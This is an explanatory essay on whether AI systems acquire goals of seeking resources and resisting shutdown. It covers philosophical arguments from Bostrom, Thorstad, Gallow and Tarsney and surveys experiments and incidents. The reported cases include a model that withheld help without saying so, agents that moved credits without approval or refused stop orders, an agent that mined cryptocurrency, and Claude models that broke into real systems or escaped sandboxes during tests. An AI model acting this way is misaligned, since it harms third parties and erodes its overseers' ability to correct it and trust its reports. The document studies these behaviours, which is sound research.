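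Whatever the cause, nobody had asked for this behaviour or meant to train it, so it counts against premise 3. It appears to be rare. In OpenAI's own daily use, Astra's reasoning showed it deciding to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of requests about capabilities, though the true rates may be higher because Astra didn't always write such decisions down. Astra did less than its assigned work rather than going further, and it took nothing and resisted nobody. But people rely on this kind of work to find out whether an AI will go further. An editor who asked such a model to look for misleading newsletters might get a thin report and conclude that there were hardly any.

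## Whether almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources

Suppose the AI company solves all these training problems, so that the magazine's AI wants exactly what the editor asks for, which is more subscribers. Money and other companies' mailing lists would help the AI win them, and it can't win any if the publisher cancels its contract. So it may have a reason to seek money, access and its own survival, although nobody trained it to care about them. Premise 4 would then be false, because the AI would have acquired other aims from the work itself.

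### Why a chess robot might resist the off switch

Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. His example, explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess while it's off, so it will try to stop people from turning it off. It will also try to break into other computers, copy itself and take resources. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and a goal about chess gives the robot no reason to avoid hurting people.

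The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some things would improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, but most file them because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. An AI could likewise seek money because it helps with other goals, without having an urge to get it.

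Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, makes a similar point using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is that a thing must meet certain conditions to serve a given end. A saw, for example, must be hard in order to cut. People give an AI its end, as premise 2 says, but they don't choose what that end requires. Fourie concludes that people should expect to manage instrumental goals rather than eliminate them.

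Bostrom's most dramatic prediction, unlimited acquisition, concerns a superintelligence that has no rivals and can easily send self-copying probes into space. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use the extra matter to build defences. But he grants that an agent without such technology may often find that more resources aren't worth the effort of getting them, and that competition with equally powerful agents complicates the argument. The magazine's AI is in that position, and looking for money would take time away from the newsletter.

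### Useful, pursued or pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
3. They will probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom's thesis moves in a single sentence from the claim that resources are useful for a wide range of goals to the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even an agent that did pursue power ruthlessly might stop far short of catastrophe, just as most bank robbers don't want to rule the world.

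Something useful may also not be worth the time or effort it takes to get. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow says in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he'd rather have the time. People who say that a superintelligence "will be incentivised" to gain power may mean only that it would benefit from having power. That's much easier to show than that it would be rational to pursue it.

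The bank example is convincing because we know Thorstad has other values. An AI that wanted only subscribers would have no scruples, so it would hold back only when acquiring resources would set back that goal. Whether premise 4 holds therefore depends partly on how much else people have trained the AI to care about. The reassuring view can also be wrong without a catastrophe. If the magazine's AI hides $1,000 from the publisher because the money will be useful later, it has already gone beyond its job.

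### Russell, LeCun and the coffee robot

When LeCun shared *Don't Fear the Terminator* online in September 2019, Stuart Russell objected in the comments. He described a simple mathematical model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the robot would press the button even though it has no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power.

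Suppose the coffee is worth one point and there is a 1% chance that the person will intervene. The robot can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the button alone, and 1 point if it presses the button and disables the person. The gain is only 0.01 points, but the robot has a reason to press because nothing else in the model affects its score. This is a good answer to the 2019 essay.

In the same calculation, a small penalty for pressing the button reverses the result. If the robot loses 0.02 points for pressing it, its expected score is only 0.98, so it leaves the button alone. LeCun's main reply was that people could easily add terms like this to a machine's objective, and would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without them. He said that cars would also kill people if they had no brakes, but we build them with brakes.

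A penalty for one action leaves many other harmful actions unpenalized, though. A robot that loses points for pressing the button might lock the kitchen door instead. Russell thought there was no hope of working out the right values in advance and writing them into a machine. He wanted machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore act cautiously. Today's language models weaken his objection somewhat, since developers no longer have to list every forbidden action. A model that has learned what people mean by "don't hurt anyone" can apply it to locking the door as well as pressing the button. But the model also has to be motivated to follow the instruction, which is the problem with premise 3.

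LeCun also said that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. He's right about a robot with a single errand, as long as it doesn't keep trying to make sure the coffee arrived. But the robot could still do harm before it delivers the coffee, and many jobs, such as finding subscribers for a magazine, are never finished.

He added that designers should be able to change a machine's objective when it misbehaves, much as societies pass new laws. This is probably his best suggestion, but it works only if the machine allows the change. An agent whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fetch less coffee if someone gives it a new goal, so by Bostrom's argument it has a reason to prevent that.

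Russell and LeCun drew different lessons from Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a measure. Russell took this as proof that clever people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system. LeCun thought it was unremarkable, because people had noticed the side effects and corrected them. Both were right, but Facebook's system could not resist correction, so the episode doesn't show that people could correct a system that did resist.

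LeCun's other two answers were about defeating a dangerous machine. He pointed out that even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as a person can die from a virus that is far less intelligent. That might stop a machine from succeeding, but it doesn't remove the machine's reason to try, and a machine that people can easily destroy has more to gain from protecting itself. He also claimed that a second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. The last claim is too strong, since general language models have replaced many programs built for a single language task. Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, thought Russell's worry was that the defending machines would have weapons and might have the wrong goals too.

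Zador objected that disabling people is a poor way to get coffee because people retaliate. He compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural choice. Russell answered that pressing the button that disables a person is the best choice in the model as he had defined it. That's true, but in the real world, pressing it has more drawbacks and the robot has more alternatives. A robot that can ask for help or wait five minutes may not need the button.

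LeCun then claimed that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones do, citing orangutans, which he said don't try to dominate each other. Orangutans do show that a fairly intelligent creature needn't seek power. But they may not see what power could get them, or may want other things more, so they don't show that instrumental goals would be weak in an AI that plans for months.

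Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem while Russell was not, which may explain some of the disagreement. But neither Russell nor LeCun had shown how often designers would succeed. Russell had shown only that an ordinary goal can give a machine a reason to disable people, and LeCun only that good designers could remove that reason.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

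Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to make the dispute precise by asking how many possible goals would favour seeking power. Suppose an AI can either shut down for good or stay on. If it stays on, it can settle into running a magazine, running a shop or playing chess. We don't know its goal, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes at random from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to get the highest value, and three of the four require the AI to stay on, so staying on is best three times in four.

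The result doesn't really depend on chance. Any four different values, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest value goes to an outcome that requires staying on. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" goals favour an action, they mean most rearrangements of any given set of values.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a position as the average score an agent could get from it across many possible goals, assuming it always acts optimally. If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, a position that leads to only one outcome has a power of 1/2, since the agent must take whatever value that outcome has. With two outcomes the agent can pick the better one and averages 2/3, and with three it averages 3/4. This is a reasonable measure of having options, but an agent can have more power in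 this sense without anyone else having less.

The theorem also covers more complicated environments. If one choice leads to a region that contains a copy of everything another choice offers, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger region as the smaller one, under certain conditions. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), strengthened an earlier result about shutdown in one toy environment from at least half of rearrangements to at least three quarters. It also suggests that dying immediately would be best for Pac-Man under perhaps only one goal in a million.

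These results are about perfectly optimal agents in a known environment with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend them to systems that learn, and did not predict when AI might seek power on a large scale. The biggest difference between the theorem's setting and real AI development, though, is that developers don't choose goals at random.

Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Say he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he had a 50% chance of becoming one. If we add blackmail and murder as options, most rearrangements favour a crime, but he is no more dangerous than before. Likewise, an AI company that rewards its model for stopping when the editor says stop is trying hard to produce one of the unusual arrangements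 that favour stopping.

This is a strong objection to treating three in four as a forecast. But real goals could also favour staying on more often than random ones do. People train agents to finish jobs, and an agent can't finish a job while it's off. If training gives a model a general goal of completing its tasks, nearly every task gives it some reason to keep running. We'd have to look at what training produces to find out which effect is larger, because we can't learn that by counting rearrangements.

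Thorstad also raises an objection he calls the Dreamland Problem. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the AI can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If the small example had nine ways of counting sheep and still only three ways of staying in the outside world, nine of the twelve outcomes would be in Dreamland, and the same reasoning would show that most goals favour going there. Either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or we must accept that an AI would care very little about which sheep it counts.

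The AI presumably wouldn't care, because the goals people give AI are mostly about the outside world. But this answer relies on knowing what the AI wants, which the theorem was meant to avoid. It brings us back to Russell's argument, which starts from one particular goal, fetching coffee, and doesn't depend on counting goals.

Thorstad also argues that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which isn't the same as trying to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. He's right that this leaves a large gap. But resisting shutdown matters for premise 4 even if the AI never does anything worse, because LeCun's plan for correcting mistakes depends on AI not resisting.

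*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem of random goals. It treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal is, so it needs no assumptions about which goals are likely. But it concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. In the coffee example, the robot has a reason to press the button whether the person intervenes 1% of the time or 50%, but whether a penalty of 0.02 will stop it depends on how strong that reason is.

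### What a random agent would choose

Gallow grants Bostrom's side that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, might have random desires, and asks what it would then do. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he lets Sia care about everything that happens, including its own actions, so it might prefer to keep calculating digits of π rather than stop to seize the world's computers. For any two courses of action in a single decision, Sia is then just as likely to prefer one as the other, even if we know that one brings in more resources.

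He does find some biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results, and it tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose freely between two prizes, or change them in a way that settles which prize it will take. If the value of each result is a random draw from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times in three, because keeping them gives it the better of two draws instead of a single one. This supports Bostrom and is a problem for LeCun's plan to update a machine's objective.

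Sia also favours choices that lead to more choices. If someone offers it one of ten prizes each day, and the game ends when it takes one, it usually waits, because today's prize is its favourite only one time in ten. Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues up to this point, but he doesn't think this preference amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so a random Sia will probably play.

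A bias toward an action doesn't make that action likely. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they're more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Similarly, Sia might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still very unlikely to exterminate humanity.

Gallow shows convincingly that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't follow from ignorance about an AI's goals. But the roulette example shows how little an agent with random goals resembles anything people would build. An AI that has to run a magazine next month has an obvious reason not to play, so Gallow's results don't reassure us much about it. He might not disagree, since he thinks we need careful empirical work on what future AI systems will want.

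Tarsney gives the best reply to Gallow. He defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including how likely it can make each one. If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Gallow had objected that a similar definition makes the value of power trivial, because power is useful to an agent that gives up nothing to get it, but so are birthday candles.

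Tarsney answers that an agent may also make sacrifices and take risks to gain power. Suppose an agent expects a score of 0.6 in its current position and 0.9 in a more powerful one, but gets 0 if it tries to move and fails. It will try as long as the risk of failure is below one in three. These numbers don't follow from the definition alone, but they show why the result isn't trivial. An agent that would take a 30% risk of ruin for a better position is more worrying than one that accepts power only when it has nothing to lose.

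He also proves that we often can't predict a choice from how much power each option gives. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one terrible will rule out the terrible one, while an agent that values only one outcome will raise the chance of that one. Neither option gives more power for every purpose, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about what the agent wants.

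Most decisions at a magazine are like this. A bigger advertising budget might come with closer supervision, and a partnership with a seed company would bring in readers but limit what the magazine can print. Tarsney thinks the prediction gets much stronger for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt almost any agent unless its prospects were already very good or the downsides of trying were too great. In a world with many powerful agents, where trying to gain power is risky, he thinks we may be able to predict rather little from instrumental convergence.

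Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than they first appear to. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI will have random goals, and he leaves open whether developers can easily train away the tendency to seek power. Agents can also sometimes have power without fighting over it. If friends are ordering a pizza and everyone will go along with whatever anyone suggests, each of them has complete power over the toppings. They come into conflict when they want different things and won't give way.

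### A compost article and a subscription drive

Suppose the editor asks the magazine's AI for 800 words on compost by Friday. The quickest way to do this is to write the article. Gallow describes an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to hoard resources or develop new technology, you'd wait longer.

Even an agent with a small goal can have a reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom points out that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check that it had made 32. Each check adds less certainty, but if the agent doesn't care about saving effort, it has no reason to stop. At the magazine, the AI might be 99.9% sure that the editor has the article, and another check might raise that to 99.99%. If the AI requires a gain of even a tenth of a percentage point to justify a check, it stops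 at 99.9%. So a bounded task needs a limit on effort as well as on the result.

If the editor drops the article on Wednesday, an AI that wants the article to exist by Friday could still have a reason to resist. The benefit of resisting is small because the task is bounded. Wanting to do what the editor currently asks can remove that benefit, since the AI then has no reason to continue the article.

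Now suppose the editor asks for as many subscribers as possible. This goal has no upper limit, and more money nearly always helps. The AI can legitimately seek money by asking the publisher for a bigger budget. But it could also hide $1,000 of unspent money in a prepaid advertising account. Say this would bring in 40 more subscribers if the publisher didn't find out, but if the publisher did, it would end the campaign and the AI would lose 500 subscribers. With a 20% chance of discovery, the AI expects a net loss of 68 subscribers from hiding the money, so it decides not to hide it.

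Then the AI company releases a more capable model, which is better at bookkeeping and has only a 5% chance of getting caught. The expected gain from hiding the money is 13 subscribers, so the model hides it. Only its ability to get away with this has changed. Its goal is the same as before, and nobody trained it to like money or secrecy.

An AI that also cared about honesty might leave the $1,000 alone, but if it treated honesty as worth a fixed number of subscribers, a scheme that won more than that number would outweigh it. It would be safer if it refused to deceive the publisher no matter how many subscribers it could win. Tarsney allows that an agent could be this strongly averse to seeking power, in which case no prospect of power would be certain to tempt it. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is similar, although he admits he sometimes bends his scruples.

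Premise 4 is therefore roughly true of the compost article but false of the subscription drive, because that work does give the AI a reason to want money and to avoid correction. Whether the AI acts on that reason depends on what else it wants and what it can get away with.

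## How often AI agents take resources or resist limits unasked

In the invented magazine example, the AI hid $1,000 from the publisher once its chance of getting caught fell to 5%. Researchers have put real models in similar positions and counted how often they take something nobody gave them or refuse to stop.

These counts are hard to interpret because an AI could take resources for several reasons. Suppose it moves $600 from the photography budget into advertising without permission. It might do this because the money helps with the job the editor assigned, in which case the behavior should stop when money wouldn't help. It might have misunderstood which budgets it could use, in which case the behavior should stop once the editor states the rule plainly. It might be imitating what people in its training text do when money runs short, and then the behavior should vary with the kind of story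 the situation resembles. Or it might pursue money whatever the job is, and then the behavior should appear in many different jobs, including ones where money is useless.

An agent that leaves the photography budget alone may be honest, or it may not have found out how to make a transfer. The better experiments are designed to separate an agent's tendency to take money from its ability to do so.

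### Shortcuts in office work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven jobs that a remote office worker might do. In one, a company is about to run out of cloud computing credits, and the agent has to keep its services running. It may scale the services down or request an extension. The shortcut is to move credits from another team without the finance department's approval, which company policy requires. In other jobs, the shortcut is to disable a control that will soon shut down a machine, or to leave hidden notes for future sessions. The instructions never suggest the shortcut, so the agent has to come across it in the files and tools.

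Each model did each job three times under eight sets of conditions, which makes 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. They had little need of it, since they finished 98.9% of the jobs in which an honest route was open. The conditions made a large difference, as the counts for six of them show:

| Conditions | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route open | 4 |
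| Same, but success described as critical | 4 |
| Rule worded vaguely | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the job | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the honest route raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling the agent that success was critical didn't raise it. Agents with permission almost stopped using the shortcut when it no longer helped with the job, which is what we'd expect if they wanted the credits only as a means and not for their own sake.

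The 5.1% includes 18 runs in which the agent had permission, so it isn't quite a rate of rule-breaking. The rate is also 5.1% in the conditions that clearly forbade the shortcut, but excluding the runs with no honest alternative lowers it to about 2%.

Vague rules explain some of the cases, but not the 37 in which the rule was clear and the honest route was blocked. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reviewed the records of all 86 runs and confirmed that in 83 the agent was taking a shortcut to finish its job. In 74 of those, it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the relevant rule or limit. Most of these agents had therefore at least seen the rule, though they may not have understood it.

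All ten models had the same jobs and the same reasons to cheat, but two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the cloud credits ran short and there was no honest way to finish the job, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. An agent therefore won't necessarily take a shortcut just because it is useful, and the models' training probably explains much of the difference between them.

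The researchers then reran the blocked jobs on which the two Gemini models had taken the shortcut most often. The models took it in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when the instructions included a reminder of the policy. Giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck worked as well as the reminder. The samples are small, but the results suggest that some agents cheat partly because they have no acceptable way to fail. A publisher could easily fix that by telling its AI whom to contact when the budget runs out.

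### Administrators that refused to stop

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models on looking after a computer system. Each model did ten maintenance tasks in a row, ten times under each of four sets of conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. An AI judge looked for power-seeking, such as an agent creating an account for an auditor and also giving itself full control of the machine.

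The judge flagged 51 tasks. Human reviewers rejected 11 of those flags, which left 40 tasks, or 1.4% of all those judged. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model exceeded 1.54%. The reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed. They agreed with the judge on the whole sample and assumed that the rest were fine too, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

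Azarm and colleagues checked whether the rates were low only because the judge missed things by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain privileges and to carry on despite orders to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, which shows that the model could seek power and that the judge could detect it. Grok 4 Fast's perfect record is less impressive, because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five attempts and finished fewer than half. Across all the models, the judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps but only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer, so agents seem to overstep mostly when they're struggling, as in the office jobs.

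Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was partly due to confusion. It had access to the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them before anyone had assigned them, guessing at what they involved. This went beyond its assigned work, but it looks more like a misunderstanding of the task list than an attempt to gain power.

Azarm and colleagues also tested for a wish to survive by warning some agents that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests. With the warning alone, the judge flagged 1% of tasks, compared with 2% without it. The warning did affect Claude Opus 4.6, but mostly by making it do extra work, possibly out of self-preservation. It often went back to repair earlier failures and said openly that it was doing so to get above 70%.

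These rates exclude refusals to abandon the task, which were much more common and which Azarm and colleagues counted separately as resistance to changing goals. Partway through the task, the researchers sent the agents a security alert ordering them to abandon it, along with a verification code from their original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60 to 70%.

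The agents probably refused more because the sender's authority was unclear than because they were trying to keep running. Claude argued that the alert was a trick because it arrived as an ordinary user's message and an attacker could have copied the code. The researchers had no other way to send Claude an order during a run. GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message, though there was no system for signing messages. It is useful for an agent that handles money to be suspicious of strangers who claim authority, but an editor who sends an urgent order to stop might then have to prove who they are while the newsletter is still going out.

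### Survival in a toy world

If models pick up motives from human writing, a wish to survive should be among the easiest to find. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) looked for one in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic computer model of a society competing for food. The agents live on a grid and have no instruction to stay alive. They lose energy with every move and die when they run out. They can share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

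In the harshest test, two agents start next to each other with little energy and no food in sight. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy instead. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so each model probably had six trials, with GPT-4o attacking in five.

Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced GPT-4o's attacks from five in six to one in six. Imitation is the best explanation for the attacks, and Masumori and Ikegami trace them to the survival reasoning found throughout human writing. They also think theرduction may show a genuine survival instinct, since the model became peaceful when its life was no longer at stake. But a model continuing a survival story would also change its behaviour when the story became a game. The prompts encouraged such a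 story by listing killing a neighbour for its energy as an option and asking agents to describe their "thoughts and feelings". The agents had no assigned job, so they can't have attacked to complete one.

In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure from the far side of a poisoned area and warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o always went for the treasure when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it had to cross poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed every time. An agent might avoid the poison to stay alive, or because it expects to die before reaching the treasure. In either case, some of the most capable models crossed most often, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that a survival drive grows with ability.

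### What reinforcement learning did to one model

Continuing to run and holding resources help an agent succeed, so we might expect reinforcement learning to strengthen power-seeking. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this on Olmo 3, the open model in which an earlier test had found no reward-seeking. They took 16 snapshots of a small version during its training and gave each one the same 76 written scenarios, on topics such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. An AI judge decided whether each reply contained that kind of reasoning.

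The rate was 25% after the model had learned to imitate good answers. It rose to 38% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 12% by the end. In a larger version of the model, tested only after the imitation stage and at the end, the rate fell from 36% to 22%.

The final drop makes sense if power-seeking is only a means to an end, because resisting shutdown doesn't help a model solve an equation. But the experiment measured only the model's written replies, not its actions. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of replies on average, and on 55% at the peak. The researchers also cut off every reply at about one long page, so if training taught the model to reason at greater length, some later replies may have ended before they reached a plan. The result is decent evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't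 always increase this kind of reasoning, but we can't infer much from it about agents that train with real tools.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME, an agent from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, did train with real tools. Its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an outside attack or a badly configured network, but the alerts kept recurring at times when the agent was running code. ROME had used the servers' graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Its instructions didn't call for either action, and neither was needed to complete the tasks.

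This is the closest example in the evidence of an AI taking resources for itself. *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but doesn't explain what goal they served. It's hard to see how mining coins would help an agent repair a program. Unclear instructions are also a poor explanation, since nothing in the tasks suggested mining.

Imitation is a more plausible explanation. ROME had learned from about a million collections of computer code and from commands that people had posted on developer forums. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests that some of this training data may have concerned cryptocurrency mining. While trying many actions during training, ROME could have copied this use of powerful chips from the data.

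ROME certainly took something nobody had given it, but we don't know whether it wanted money. That would be a better explanation if the agent had mined in many different tasks, protected the proceeds or found a use for them. *Let It Flow* reports that the alerts recurred across several runs, but not how many involved mining or who would have received the coins.

### Four break-ins during security tests

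Much more is known about four incidents involving Claude. Anthropic disclosed three of them in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), then added a fourth and revised its explanation in September. In each test, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Claude went beyond the assignment by breaking into the systems of real organisations.

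Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant a malicious software package in a public repository. It needed an email account to publish the package and a phone number to open the account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. This is very close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, because the model sought money only as a means to its goal. It eventually found a free email service and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of them leaked a password, and Mythos 5 used it to get into a security company's database.

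Throughout the run, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic accepted this explanation in July, then tested it. Researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. Mythos 5 had read only 1% of it that way during the run. Stronger hints that the target was real made the model more likely to admit the possibility, but hardly changed what it did. Only a message stating outright that the host was on the public internet made it abandon its original route every time. Anthropic now blames recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

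Clear instructions helped, but their effect faded. A reminder to leave all other systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more steps since. An AI that has been working on a campaign until March might similarly fail to follow a spending limit that the editor mentioned in January.

Unclear permission mattered more with Claude Opus 4.7. The model recognized that it had found a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise, because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. In replays, a notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted cut the model's further activity there from 69% to 23%, and a direct order from the operator cut it to zero.

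An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the quit command didn't work, and it ended up attacking someone else. The fourth model, an internal one, lost its target when the test shut down automatically, and began attacking neighbouring systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company, though in replays from that moment it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers instead offered it a way to quit without penalty just after it lost the target, it always quit, which suggests it wasn't seeking access for its own sake.

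In all four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal beyond its assignment or trying to hide what it had done. The best explanation is clearly that Claude was trying to complete its tasks. But a tendency to finish a task whatever gets in the way can itself be a goal, and nobody asked for a tendency strong enough to override the interests of strangers. Anthropic suspects that such behaviour comes mainly from training that rewarded cheating. It trained one version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flawed tasks, and that version attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the company's ordinary models did.

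The faulty setup doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given it internet access.

### Models that suspect a test

Newer Claude models do much better on tests of this kind. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often they used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping:

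| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside passwords or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Lack of skill doesn't explain the improvement, because Mythos 5.2 is better at finding security flaws than Opus 5.5 and roughly twice as good as Mythos 5.1 by the measure the makers of the Firefox browser use.

Mythos 5.2 says more often than earlier Claude models did that it suspects it's being tested, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The model may have become more restrained, or it may have become better at detecting when restraint will earn a good score, as a reward-seeking model would.

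Suspecting that a situation is fake can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 used the idea that nothing was real as a reason to continue. Anthropic later simulated the break-in, with an AI that actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. In every harmful run, the model correctly believed that at least part of the situation was fake. This makes the result hard to interpret, because a model may behave unusually well if it thinks it's in a safety test, but if it thinks it's playing a hacking game, it may do things it wouldn't knowingly do to a real company.

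Realistic jobs reduce this problem. In the office experiment, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 runs out of 1,680 in which an agent clearly wrote that it might be in a test. The agent behaved well in ten of those runs. In the other, a Gemini model suspected that it was in a safety test and took the shortcut anyway. But this count misses any agent that recognised the test and didn't write it down.

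### A low rate across millions of runs

After finding the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million records, but most of those records had little to do with hacking. An earlier search covered about 141,000 security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. Six of the seven runs were among them, or about one in 23,500. In the simulated version, which deliberately put models in the worst situation, the rate for Mythos 5 was 82%. These figures cover different models, but they show that the rate depends heavily on how often models are in a situation that could lead to a break-in.

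We can estimate the number of oversteps people should expect by separating the two:

expected oversteps = number of jobs × share of jobs with a temptation × rate when tempted

Suppose a model does a million office jobs a day, and every honest route is blocked in one job out of a thousand. If it takes a forbidden shortcut in 17.6% of those jobs, as the average agent did in the office experiment, that makes 176 forbidden shortcuts a day. A model that took no shortcuts in 168 runs could still have a true rate of nearly 2%, which would mean almost 20 a day under the same assumptions.

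Low rates also add up for a single customer. If the magazine's AI has one real opportunity to overstep each week and does so 2% of the time, there's about a 65% chance it will overstep at least once in a year, assuming the weeks are independent.

Most of these oversteps would be minor, like borrowing from the photography budget. Anthropic reports that unwanted actions of the kind it monitors for occurred in fewer than 0.01% of Mythos 5.1's monitored outputs, and that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. At ten million outputs a day, that could still mean almost a thousand such actions a day. But agents that each cut a corner for a different customer aren't working together, so their oversteps wouldn't add up to a takeover.

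Averages are less useful when many copies of a model have the same reason to break a rule at the same time. If an outage blocked the legitimate way to do the work in all million jobs, the same 17.6% rate would produce 176,000 forbidden shortcuts in a day instead of 176. The bank would still enforce its $5,000 limit that day, but the agents might not follow an instruction to stay within the budget.

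## AI given, or selected for, a drive to acquire resources

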